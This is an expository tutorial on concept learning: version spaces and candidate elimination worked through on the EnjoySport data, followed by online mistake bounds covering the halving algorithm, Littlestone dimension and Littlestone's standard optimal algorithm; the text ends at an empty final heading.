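A concept $h$ is at least as general as $h'$, written $h \ge h'$, if $h$ labels 1 every instance that $h'$ labels 1. Some pairs of concepts are not comparable. Neither "sunny and strong wind" nor "sunny and cool water" is at least as general as the other, because a sunny day with strong wind may have warm water, and a sunny day with cool water may have weak wind. Both concepts are more specific than "sunny".

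The usual names for the boundary sets are $S$ and $G$, so let $D$ now stand for the data set. The specific boundary $S$ contains the members of $V(D)$ that have no strictly more specific concept in $V(D)$. The general boundary $G$ contains those with no strictly more general one. The representation theorem, in the form Mitchell gives in lecture slides for the chapter, is

$$V(D) = \{h \in C : g \ge h \ge s \text{ for some } s \in S,\ g \in G\}.$$

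It requires only that every concept in $V(D)$ lie at or above some member of $S$ and at or below some member of $G$.

To prove it, take any $h$ in the class with $g \ge h \ge s$. Then $h$ labels every positive example 1 because $s$ does, and every negative example 0 because $g$ does, so $h$ is consistent. Conversely, by the condition, every consistent $h$ has such an $s$ and $g$.

Finite classes always meet the condition. If a consistent $h$ is not in $S$, some consistent concept is strictly more specific. Repeating this step from the new concept gives a sequence of increasingly specific concepts. No concept can appear twice, so in a finite class the sequence must end at a member of $S$. The same argument with increasingly general concepts leads to a member of $G$.

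The formula can fail for an infinite class. For the thresholds on all positive integers, $n$ examples with label 1 can leave the version space $\{f_j : j > n\}$. Its most specific member is $f_{n+1}$, but it has no most general member, so $G$ is empty and the formula gives the empty set. Adding the constant function 1 to the class fixes this. An exercise in the textbook has the opposite problem, with no most specific member. Its concepts are open intervals $a < x < b$ of real numbers, and any such interval around a finite set of positive examples can shrink slightly and still contain them. Using closed intervals instead fixes this.

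### Four training days

The training data are these four days:

| Day | Sky | AirTemp | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny | Warm | Normal | Strong | Warm | Same | 1 |
| 2 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Warm | Same | 1 |
| 3 | Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | Warm | Change | 0 |
| 4 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Cool | Change | 1 |

The learner starts with the concept that labels every day 0 in $S$ and the one that labels every day 1 in $G$. The boundaries then move as follows:

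| After day | $S$ | $G$ | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(\varnothing, \varnothing, \varnothing, \varnothing, \varnothing, \varnothing)$ | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 973 |
| 1 | (Sunny, Warm, Normal, Strong, Warm, Same) | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 64 |
| 2 | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 32 |
| 3 | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) | (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, Same) | 28 |
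| 4 | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 6 |

On a positive example, the learner deletes any member of $G$ that labels the example 0. It replaces each member of $S$ that labels the example 0 with that member's minimal generalizations, the most specific concepts above it that label the example 1. It keeps only the generalizations that lie at or below some member of $G$, and then removes any member of $S$ that is more general than another. A conjunction has just one minimal generalization, which changes every requirement that the example violates to "?", so $S$ never has more than one member here. Day 2 differs from day 1 only in humidity, so the learner drops that requirement.

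For a negative example, the learner instead deletes any member of $S$ that labels it 1, and replaces each member of $G$ that does so with its minimal specializations. This can make $G$ branch. On day 3, any of seven single requirements would make (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) reject the example: Sunny, Cloudy, warm air, normal humidity, weak wind, cool water or an unchanged forecast. Only three of them are compatible with the first two days. The learner finds these three by comparing each candidate with $S$. It doesn't need to look at the old examples again, because any concept at least as general as a member of $S$ labels all past positive examples 1, and any concept at least as specific as a member of $G$ labels all past negative ones 0.

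Day 4 has label 1 and a changed forecast, so it contradicts (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, Same). Any more specific version of that concept would still label day 4 as 0, and any more general version would label some negative example 1. The learner therefore deletes the concept, along with every surviving concept that rejects day 3 only by requiring an unchanged forecast.

A copy of one of these four days would move neither boundary, because every member of $S$ and $G$ already labels it correctly.

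### Classifying new days

The textbook uses the six remaining conjunctions to classify four new days. Day A is (Sunny, Warm, Normal, Strong, Cool, Change), B is (Rainy, Cold, Normal, Weak, Warm, Same), C is (Sunny, Warm, Normal, Weak, Warm, Same) and D is (Sunny, Cold, Normal, Strong, Warm, Same).

| Survivor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
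| (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (Sunny, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (?, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the target is a conjunction and the labels are correct, Aldo enjoys day A and does not enjoy day B. The learner can infer this without having seen either day or identified the target. Three of the six remaining concepts label day C 1 and three label it 0, so learning its label would eliminate half of them. Two label day D 1 and four label it 0. A majority vote would therefore label D 0, but this is a guess, because either of the other two concepts could be the target.

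The learner can check whether the surviving concepts agree on a day without listing them all. They all label a day 1 exactly when every member of $S$ does, and they all label it 0 exactly when every member of $G$ does. In this example, they all assign 1 to the 8 days that are sunny and warm with strong wind, and 0 to the 32 days that are cold and not sunny. The four examples settle the labels of 40 of the 96 days, and the other 56 form the region of disagreement.

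Poole and Mackworth, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, work through a similar case about which articles a user reads, with four yes/no attributes. After five examples, only the concepts "crime" and "crime and not local" remain. The two concepts differ only on local crime articles, which make up 4 of the 16 possible kinds.

### The order of the days

The final $S$ and $G$ do not depend on the order of the examples, because the final version space does not. Order can change the intermediate boundaries, and the textbook includes an exercise on keeping them small. Since $S$ always has one member, only the size of $G$ can vary.

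| Order of days | Concepts left after each | Size of $G$ after each |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 64, 32, 28, 6 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 64, 56, 12, 6 | 1, 3, 2, 2 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 909, 60, 28, 6 | 7, 4, 3, 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 64, 32, 8, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |

It is best to put the positive days first. They make $S$ more general, which leaves fewer requirements that could be added to $G$ to reject day 3. If day 3 comes first, the learner has to store all seven specializations because nothing has ruled any of them out yet.

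### How G can grow exponentially

With six attributes, this saves little. But Haussler showed in 1988 that $G$ can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even for simple conjunctions. This happens, for example, with $2k$ yes/no attributes in $k$ pairs. The first example has every attribute true and label 1, so every surviving concept requires some subset of the attributes to be true. The next $k$ examples are negative. In the $i$-th, both attributes of pair $i$ are false and all others are true.

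A conjunction must require at least one attribute from pair $i$ to reject the $i$-th negative example. The most general conjunctions that reject all $k$ negative examples require exactly one attribute from each pair, so there are $2^k$ of them. With 40 attributes and 21 examples, $G$ has 1,048,576 members, while $S$ has one.

A second positive example, in which the first attribute of each pair is true and the second false, rules out every conjunction that requires the second attribute of any pair. Only the concept that requires all the first attributes is left. If this example arrives last, the learner must first build a $G$ with $2^k$ members and then delete all but one of them. If it arrives before the negative examples, each of those can be rejected in only one way, so $G$ never has more than one member and the learner does exponentially less work.

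Finding the members of $G$ is a form of the set-covering problem, which is to choose sets that together contain every element. Each possible requirement rejects a set of negative examples, and a conjunction must reject them all. When attributes are yes/no and there has been a positive example, the members of $G$ are the covers from which no requirement can be removed. Haussler (1986) proved in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* that finding a consistent conjunction with the fewest requirements is NP-hard, by showing that it is equivalent to finding a smallest cover. If $p$ requirements are enough to reject $m$ negative examples, a greedy method that keeps adding the requirement that rejects the most remaining negative examples uses about $p \log m$.

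With richer descriptions, processing even a single negative example can take a lot of computation. *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* (VanLehn, 1989) describes Sierra, a program that learned procedures using concepts about objects and the relations between them. Suppose $G$ contains "some object is red", $S$ contains "some red object is on a table", and a negative example shows a red block on a green block, which is on a table. The scene still matches if the concept requires only that the red object be on something, or only that there be a table. To exclude the scene, the concept has to combine the two conditions and require that the red object be on a table.

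In general, the added conditions must rule out every way of matching the concept's variables to objects in the scene, so this is again a covering problem. Sierra's original search often took 30 hours or more to process a few negative examples. VanLehn cut this to a minute or two by encoding the matches as strings of bits, which a computer can combine very quickly, but the search was still exponential.

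### Doing without G

A learner can keep only $S$, as the textbook's Find-S algorithm does. Find-S starts with the concept that labels everything 0 and generalizes it only when a positive example requires it. If the target is a conjunction and the labels are correct, Find-S can ignore the negative examples. The target is at least as general as the stored concept and labels every negative example 0, so the stored concept does too. Haussler's simplest learner also builds the most specific conjunction, but then checks it against the negative examples, so it can report when no conjunction fits. Neither algorithm determines which other concepts are still possible.

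Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, recovers that information by keeping $S$ and a list $N$ of the negative examples. When each attribute's values form a tree, as in Haussler's example, the worst-case running time is polynomial in the amount of data.

EnjoySport shows why $N$ can replace $G$. To find out whether any consistent conjunction gives a new day the label 1, the learner generalizes $S$ just enough to include that day and checks the result against $N$. For day B, which is rainy and cold with weak wind, the result is (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?). That concept also includes day 3, which is in $N$, so no consistent conjunction includes B. For day D, the result is (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?), which still excludes day 3, so D might have label 1.

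This test amounts to adding the new day to the data with label 1 and checking whether any concept fits. It is an instance of the consistency problem, which is to decide whether some concept in the class fits given data. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) uses this connection to extend version-space methods to classes where the boundary sets are exponentially large, infinite or not well defined.

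Smith and Rosenbloom (1990), in *Incremental Non-Backtracking Focusing*, gave another polynomial-time method, which uses only the positive examples and the "near misses". For plain conjunctions, a near miss is a negative example that violates exactly one requirement of the concept in $S$. They proved that, for tree-structured concepts, these examples are enough to identify the target whenever the full data are.

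To prove the plain case, suppose there has been a positive example and only the concept $s$ in $S$ survives. Dropping any one requirement of $s$ must give a concept that accepts a negative example, since otherwise that concept would survive too. Because $s$ rejects this example, the example violates only the dropped requirement and is therefore a near miss. In the exponential example, the second positive example turns all $k$ negative examples into near misses.

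### Merging version spaces

Boundary sets also make it possible to combine two version spaces without listing either. In EnjoySport, days 1 and 2 alone give the boundaries

$$S_1 = \{(\text{Sunny}, \text{Warm}, ?, \text{Strong}, \text{Warm}, \text{Same})\}, \qquad G_1 = \{(?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?)\}.$$

Days 3 and 4 alone give a specific boundary containing only the description of day 4, and a general boundary with three members, "sunny", "warm air" and "cool water". The most specific conjunction above both specific boundaries is (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?). The learner drops "cool water" from the general boundary because it is not above this conjunction. This leaves the same boundaries as processing the four days one at a time.

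In *Incremental Version-Space Merging* (1990), Hirsh made this intersection the basic step of learning. The method can intersect any sets of concepts that boundary sets can represent, including those derived from background knowledge or from data with some forms of inconsistency, not only sets of concepts that strictly fit the data. For infinite classes, the intersection of two sets with finite boundaries can lack finite boundaries. *The Common Order-Theoretic Structure of Version Spaces and ATMS's* (1990) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for merging to preserve finite representation.

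### Why the class must be restricted

Conjunctions cannot express every rule Aldo might follow. Suppose he enjoys sunny and cloudy days but not rainy ones, and the learner sees one day of each kind, all with warm air, normal humidity, strong wind, cool water and a changing forecast. The most specific conjunction that fits the sunny and cloudy days has "?" for the sky, so it also gives the rainy day the label 1. No conjunction fits all three days, so the version space is empty even though every label is correct.

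If the class allowed arbitrary disjunctions ("or" statements), it would contain every possible labelling of the 96 days, so the target would be guaranteed to be in it. The class would then have $2^{96}$ concepts (about $8 \times 10^{28}$) instead of 973. $S$ would contain only the concept that labels the observed positive days 1 and all others 0, and $G$ would contain only the concept that labels the observed negative days 0 and all others 1.

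But the version space would not help the learner predict the label of any unseen day. If $x$ is an unseen day and $h$ is a consistent concept, changing only the label that $h$ gives to $x$ produces another concept in the class. This concept agrees with $h$ on all the data, so it is also consistent. The consistent concepts therefore form pairs that differ only at $x$, and exactly half of them label $x$ as 1. This is true however many other days the learner has seen, so it would have to see all 96 to identify the target.

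With conjunctions, the learner could classify days A and B because it assumed the target was in a restricted class. Mitchell calls the assumptions that turn a learner's predictions into logical deductions its inductive bias. For candidate elimination with unanimous votes, the bias is exactly the assumption that the target belongs to $C$. A weaker restriction can still allow some disjunctions. The textbook describes a method Sebag developed in the 1990s, which builds a separate version space for each positive example and classifies new instances by combining the version spaces' votes. In several domains, it was competitive with decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods.

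## Nine functions on eight points: majority vote and the optimal learner

When the six surviving conjunctions in EnjoySport disagreed about day D, a majority vote was only a guess. No learner can get every such guess right, but a learner can choose its guesses to keep the total number of mistakes small. Littlestone's 1988 paper determined how small that total can be, and gave a class of nine functions on which majority vote makes more mistakes than necessary.

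### The game and the vote

In the online game, the learner knows the class $C$ but not the target, and predicts each label before the adversary reveals it. Sutherland and Hu (2025) point out in their lecture notes *Online Learning* that an unrestricted adversary could contradict every prediction forever. Realizability is the restriction that makes mistake bounds possible.

For a deterministic learner $A$, let $M_A(C)$ be the largest number of mistakes it makes over all targets in $C$ and all sequences of instances. The optimal mistake bound, $\mathrm{opt}(C)$, is the smallest $M_A(C)$ over all deterministic learners, however much computation they use.

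A simple strategy is to predict with any concept in the version space. Each mistake removes at least that concept, so the learner makes at most $|C| - 1$ mistakes. The halving algorithm does better by predicting the label that most concepts in the version space give. It then removes every concept that was wrong. Ties can be broken either way, and here the algorithm predicts 0.

**Theorem.** *If $C$ is finite and the target is in $C$, the halving algorithm makes at most $\log_2 |C|$ mistakes.*

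Suppose the algorithm has made $M$ mistakes. Each time, at least half of the version space voted for the wrong label, and the true label removed that half. Correct predictions never enlarge the version space, so the current one, $V$, satisfies

$$|V| \le \frac{|C|}{2^M}.$$

Realizability, which the proof has not used until now, guarantees that the target is still in $V$, so $|V| \ge 1$. Therefore $2^M \le |C|$, which gives $M \le \log_2 |C|$. If no concept fitted the labels, the displayed inequality would still be true, but it would not limit $M$, because an empty $V$ satisfies it for every $M$.

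The bound can be far too high. Littlestone's first example is the class of functions $g_x$ that are 1 at a single point $x$ of $\{0,1\}^n$ and 0 everywhere else. There are $2^n$ of them, so the bound is $n$ mistakes. But only $g_x$ votes for 1 at any instance $x$. While at least three functions remain, the algorithm predicts 0, and if that is wrong, only $g_x$ is left. When two remain, any mistake leaves one. The algorithm therefore makes at most one mistake, even with $n = 10$ and 1,024 functions.

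### Halving makes three mistakes

In that example the algorithm is optimal and only the bound is loose. Littlestone's second example has the opposite problem. The instances are $a_1, \dots, a_8$, and the class consists of these nine functions:

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ | $a_5$ | $a_6$ | $a_7$ | $a_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
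| $f_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_7$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $f_8$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $f_9$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$, halving makes at most three mistakes. Let the target be $f_9$ and the sequence $a_6, a_7, a_8$.

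| Instance | Votes for 0 | Votes for 1 | Prediction | True label | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_6$ | $f_1, \dots, f_5$ | $f_6, \dots, f_9$ | 0 | 1 | $f_6, f_7, f_8, f_9$ |
| $a_7$ | $f_6, f_7$ | $f_8, f_9$ | 0 (tie) | 1 | $f_8, f_9$ |
| $a_8$ | $f_8$ | $f_9$ | 0 (tie) | 1 | $f_9$ |

Halving makes all three mistakes. The last two predictions were ties, and an adversary could have contradicted either choice, but the first mistake was avoidable. At $a_6$, the five functions that vote for 0 are each 1 at a single point, so if the target is one of them, the learner can limit itself to one more mistake. The four that vote for 1 give all four possible pairs of labels to $a_7$ and $a_8$, so if the target is one of these, the adversary can force two more. Halving predicts 0 because more functions vote for it, even though the smaller group can cause more mistakes.

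### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

Littlestone used trees to measure how many mistakes a set of concepts can still cause. A mistake tree for $C$ is a binary tree whose nodes are nonempty subsets of $C$, with $C$ at the root. Each internal node has an instance attached. The node's left child contains the concepts in the node that label the instance 0, and its right child contains those that label it 1. Every node is therefore the version space of the examples on the path to it.

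The tree is complete, with depth $k$, if every path from the root to a leaf has exactly $k$ steps. For the nine functions, a complete tree of depth 2 has $a_6$ at the root:

| Label of $a_6$ | Next instance | Leaf if its label is 0 | Leaf if its label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a_1$ | $f_2, f_3, f_4, f_5$ | $f_1$ |
| 1 | $a_7$ | $f_6, f_7$ | $f_8, f_9$ |

The two branches use different second instances. This is allowed, because an adversary can choose the next instance after seeing what happened at $a_6$.

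The Littlestone dimension, $\mathrm{Ldim}(C)$, is the depth of the deepest complete mistake tree for $C$. It is infinite if there are such trees of every depth, and $-1$ if $C$ is empty. Littlestone wrote it as $K(C)$. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) introduced the current name and gave a definition for classes of any size.

A set with one concept has dimension 0, since it has nothing to split. Any set with two or more concepts has dimension at least 1, because two of them differ at some instance. In general, a complete tree of depth $d + 1$ consists of a root instance and two complete trees of depth $d$ below it. If $V_{x,y}$ is the set of concepts in $V$ that give $x$ the label $y$, then for every nonempty $V$ of finite dimension,

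$$\mathrm{Ldim}(V) = 1 + \max_{x} \min\bigl(\mathrm{Ldim}(V_{x,0}),\ \mathrm{Ldim}(V_{x,1})\bigr).$$

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, start from an equivalent rule to find exact dimensions for intervals. For the nine functions, it takes only a few lines:

| First instance | Concepts with label 0: number, Ldim | Concepts with label 1: number, Ldim | Smaller Ldim |
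|---|---|---|---|
| any of $a_1, \dots, a_5$ | 8, 2 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| $a_6$ | 5, 1 | 4, 2 | 1 |
| $a_7$ | 7, 2 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| $a_8$ | 7, 2 | 2, 1 | 1 |

The largest number in the last column is 1, so the class has dimension 2.

The leaves of a complete tree of depth $d$ are $2^d$ disjoint nonempty sets of concepts. A finite class therefore needs at least $2^d$ concepts to have dimension $d$, so $\mathrm{Ldim}(C) \le \log_2 |C|$. Classes of equal size can have different dimensions. The set $f_1, \dots, f_5$ has dimension 1. Littlestone's drawing of a mistake tree uses another class of five functions, in which the $i$-th function maps a string of five bits to its $i$-th bit. Some string splits these functions into groups of two and three, and other strings split each group again, so this class has dimension 2.

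### The standard optimal algorithm

Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm (SOA) updates the version space as halving does, but predicts by comparing Littlestone dimensions instead of sizes. At an instance $x$ it predicts 1 if $\mathrm{Ldim}(V_{x,1}) > \mathrm{Ldim}(V_{x,0})$, and 0 otherwise. After a wrong prediction, the remaining version space has a smaller Littlestone dimension than before, which lowers the maximum number of further mistakes.

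As the last table shows, $a_6$ is the only first instance at which the two algorithms disagree. On the sequence that cost halving three mistakes, again with target $f_9$, the SOA does the following:

| Instance | Ldim if the label is 0 | Ldim if the label is 1 | Prediction | True label | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_6$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | $f_6, f_7, f_8, f_9$ |
| $a_7$ | 1 | 1 | 0 (tie) | 1 | $f_8, f_9$ |
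| $a_8$ | 0 | 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 | $f_9$ |

The SOA makes two mistakes, and it never makes more on this class. At every instance, at least one of the two labels leaves a set of dimension at most 1. This remains true later, since removing concepts can't raise a dimension. The first mistake leaves the set with the smaller dimension, so the dimension is at most 1 from then on. In a set of dimension 1, at least one of the two labels leaves at most one concept. A second mistake therefore leaves only the target, so the SOA can't make a third.

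The SOA isn't better on every sequence, though. Suppose all eight instances arrive in the order $a_6, a_7, a_8, a_1, \dots, a_5$. The numbers of mistakes for each possible target are:

| Target | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | $f_4$ | $f_5$ | $f_6$ | $f_7$ | $f_8$ | $f_9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SOA | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

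Over the nine targets, halving makes 12 mistakes in total and the SOA makes 13. If all targets were equally likely, halving would make slightly fewer mistakes on average with the points in this order. The SOA guarantees a lower maximum number of mistakes.

In larger classes, the difference in the maximum can be large. Take instances $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and, for each $i$ from 1 to $k$, a group of $2^{i-1}$ functions that are 0 on $x_1, \dots, x_i$ and 1 on $x_{i+1}, \dots, x_k$. Give each of these functions a private instance, where it is 1 and all other functions are 0. Add one function $e$ that is 1 on $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and 0 at every private instance. The class has $2^k$ functions.

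Let the target be $e$ and the sequence be $x_k, x_{k-1}, \dots, x_1$. At $x_i$, the survivors are $e$ and groups 1 to $i$. Group $i$ is exactly half of them and labels $x_i$ as 0, so halving predicts 0 and is wrong. It makes $k$ mistakes, the most its bound allows. Another learner could treat $e$ as its own group, use binary search to find the target's group, and predict 0 at private instances until one is labelled 1. It makes at most $\lfloor \log_2(k+1) \rfloor + 1$ mistakes. With $k = 10$, halving makes ten mistakes and this learner makes at most four.

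### The optimal mistake bound equals the Littlestone dimension

Littlestone proved the general result for every finite class: $\mathrm{opt}(C) = \mathrm{Ldim}(C)$, and the SOA achieves it. The proof has two halves.

*No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than $\mathrm{Ldim}(C)$ mistakes.* The adversary uses a complete mistake tree of depth $d = \mathrm{Ldim}(C)$. Starting at the root, it presents the node's instance, waits for the prediction, and announces the opposite label. It then moves to the child for that label and repeats. After $d$ rounds the learner has made $d$ mistakes and the adversary is at a leaf. The leaf is a nonempty set of concepts that fit all $d$ labels, so any of them can serve as the target.

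The adversary gains no advantage over a deterministic learner by choosing the target last, since it could simulate the learner beforehand and fix the same target at the start.

The tree also explains halving's third mistake. After the labels $(a_6, 1)$ and $(a_7, 1)$, the adversary is at the leaf $\{f_8, f_9\}$, where it can present $a_8$ and force one more mistake on any learner. This branch is longer than the guaranteed depth of 2, and because halving predicted 0 at $a_6$, the adversary gained a mistake by entering it. The SOA predicts 1 at $a_6$. The adversary can then announce 0, which forces a mistake but leaves $f_1, \dots, f_5$, where only one more is possible, or it can announce 1 and enter the longer branch without gaining a mistake.

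*The SOA makes at most $\mathrm{Ldim}(C)$ mistakes.* The key step is that each mistake lowers the dimension of the version space by at least one. Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*, give a short proof. Let $V$ be the current version space, nonempty and of dimension $k$, and suppose the SOA predicts $a$ at $x$ when the true label is $y$. By the prediction rule,

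$$\mathrm{Ldim}(V_{x,a}) \ge \mathrm{Ldim}(V_{x,y}).$$

If $\mathrm{Ldim}(V_{x,y})$ were $k$, both sets would have complete mistake trees of depth $k$. Putting these trees under a root with instance $x$ would give a complete tree of depth $k + 1$ for $V$, which contradicts $\mathrm{Ldim}(V) = k$. So the new version space, $V_{x,y}$, has dimension at most $k - 1$. The proof also works with more than two labels, even infinitely many. The tree still branches in two at each node, but the two labels may differ from node to node.

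The dimension starts at $d$, falls by at least one with each mistake, and never rises. This limits the number of mistakes only if the dimension can't fall forever. Realizability guarantees that it can't: the target stays in $V$, so $V$ is nonempty and its dimension is at least 0. The SOA therefore makes at most $d$ mistakes. $\square$

A single false label can make the SOA exceed its mistake bound. After the three examples in the SOA's run, only $f_9$ remains, and the dimension is 0. Suppose the adversary then presents $a_1$ and labels it 1. The SOA predicts 0, because $f_9(a_1) = 0$, and makes a third mistake on a class of dimension 2. This leaves the version space empty, with dimension $-1$. It stays empty after any further label, so the dimension remains $-1$ however often the adversary contradicts the learner.

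As with halving, the bound also holds for an SOA that updates its version space only after mistakes, as Ashkezari and Ben-David observe.

### Mistakes and equivalence queries

The same numbers apply to a learner that proposes complete functions. In an equivalence query, which Angluin introduced, the learner asks whether the target is a certain function. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, an instance where the two functions differ. Angluin's strategy for these queries is also a majority vote, and Daga and Ramu note that it makes at most $\log_2 |C|$ mistakes.

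Littlestone showed how to convert an online learner into a query algorithm, and vice versa. A deterministic online learner has a current hypothesis, the function that gives each instance the label the learner would predict if that instance came next. The learner can submit this function as a query. Each counterexample is then a mistake, so a learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes identifies the target with at most $M + 1$ queries. Conversely, an online learner can predict with the function in a query algorithm's latest query, and give the algorithm each wrongly predicted instance as a counterexample. The online learner then makes no more mistakes than the algorithm needs queries.

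For the nine functions, the SOA's first hypothesis is 1 at $a_6$ and 0 elsewhere, which is $f_6$. If the counterexample is $a_7$, only $f_8$ and $f_9$ remain, and the next query is $f_8$. If that is wrong too, the target is $f_9$, and the third query confirms it. Halving's first hypothesis is 0 everywhere, which is not one of the nine functions. After the counterexample $a_6$, the SOA's hypothesis also becomes 0 everywhere. The conversion therefore requires a teacher who accepts queries about functions outside $C$.

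### What a random learner can save

The theorem is about deterministic learners. A learner that tosses coins can make fewer mistakes on average if the adversary has to fix each label before seeing the result. Ben-David and colleagues noted that this reduces the number of mistakes by at most a factor of two. An adversary can take a complete tree of depth $d$ and follow a random path down it. Each label is then a fair coin toss that the learner can't predict, so the expected number of mistakes is $d/2$.

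Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) showed in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that the optimal expected number of mistakes is exactly half the largest average length of a random path in a certain kind of tree. The tree's branches can have different lengths, but each branch must fit some concept in the class.

For the nine functions, the best tree again starts with $a_6$. If the label is 1, it continues with $a_7$ and $a_8$, for two more steps. If the label is 0, it goes through $a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4$ until one of them has label 1, which takes $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 = 1.875$ steps on average. The average length of a path is

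$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 1.875) = 2.9375,$$

so the optimal expected number of mistakes is about 1.47. The best deterministic learner can guarantee only 2.

### Comparison with VC dimension

A shattered set of instances also gives a mistake tree, but one in which the adversary doesn't adapt. Suppose $C$ shatters $\{v_1, \dots, v_k\}$. Put $v_1$ at the root, $v_2$ at both nodes below it, $v_3$ at all four nodes below those, and so on. Every path assigns a list of labels to $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and since $C$ shatters the set, some concept produces that list. No node is empty, so this is a complete mistake tree of depth $k$. Together with the count of leaves, this shows that every nonempty finite class satisfies

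$$\mathrm{VCdim}(C) \le \mathrm{Ldim}(C) \le \log_2 |C|.$$

Either inequality can be far from an equality:

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | $\lfloor \log_2 \lvert C \rvert \rfloor$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine functions | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Functions that are 1 at one of 1,024 points | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Eight thresholds | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The nine functions shatter $\{a_7, a_8\}$, so an adversary can force two mistakes on this class without adapting its instances to the learner. For the thresholds, by contrast, the tree gets its depth from having different midpoints on different branches.

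### Infinite classes

When $C$ is infinite, $\log_2 |C|$ gives no bound, and Halving can't compare two infinite sets of concepts by counting them. The SOA needs only a finite Littlestone dimension. Both halves of the proof use trees and never count concepts, so they still hold. Moran and Yan describe the SOA's rule as a form of majority vote that makes sense even when both sides are infinite. They also trace the dimension to model theory, a branch of logic, where it is the finite form of Shelah's 2-rank.

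On an infinite set of instances, there are infinitely many functions that are 1 at a single point, but the class they form still has dimension 1. At any $x$, label 1 leaves a class of one function, with dimension 0, and label 0 leaves the class of all the others, with dimension 1. The SOA therefore predicts 0 until it sees a label 1, and makes at most one mistake.

Moran and Yan also treat linear subspaces. In a space of $D$-dimensional vectors, and for a fixed $d$ with $1 \le d \le D$, each concept assigns 1 to the vectors in some subspace of dimension at most $d$ and 0 to all others. Over the real numbers, with $D \ge 2$, this class is infinite, but its Littlestone dimension is $d$.

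The lower bound comes from $d$ linearly independent vectors. The span of any subset of them contains none of the others, so the class shatters the set. The upper bound comes from a learner that predicts 1 exactly on the span of the vectors it has already seen with label 1. This span lies inside the target subspace, so a prediction of 1 is never wrong. Each wrong prediction of 0 adds a dimension to the span, because the new vector lies outside it, so the learner makes at most $d$ mistakes. Since an adversary can force $\mathrm{Ldim}(C)$ mistakes on any deterministic learner, $\mathrm{Ldim}(C)$ is at most $d$.

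For subspaces of dimension at most 2 in ordinary three-dimensional space, the SOA makes the same first prediction as this learner. Let $u$ be a nonzero vector. Infinitely many of the subspaces contain $u$ and infinitely many do not, so counting doesn't favour either label. But the subspaces that contain $u$ have only one dimension left to determine, so they form a set of Littlestone dimension 1. Those that do not contain $u$ still form a set of Littlestone dimension 2, so the SOA predicts 0.

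If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, no mistake bound exists, since the adversary can pick a complete tree deeper than any proposed bound. Bousquet and colleagues distinguish classes that have only finite complete trees, though of every depth, from classes that also have a tree that continues forever along every branch. They prove that a learner can keep its mistakes finite on every realizable sequence exactly when the class has no infinite tree.

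Thresholds on the positive integers have finite trees of every depth but no infinite one. For any instance $x$ at the root, the label 0 leaves only $f_1, \dots, f_x$, and a finite set of concepts can't have an infinite tree. Thresholds on the real interval from 0 to 1 do have an infinite tree. The adversary can force a mistake in every round by presenting the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still be, contradicting the prediction, and repeating this with the half that remains.

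### A computer-checked proof

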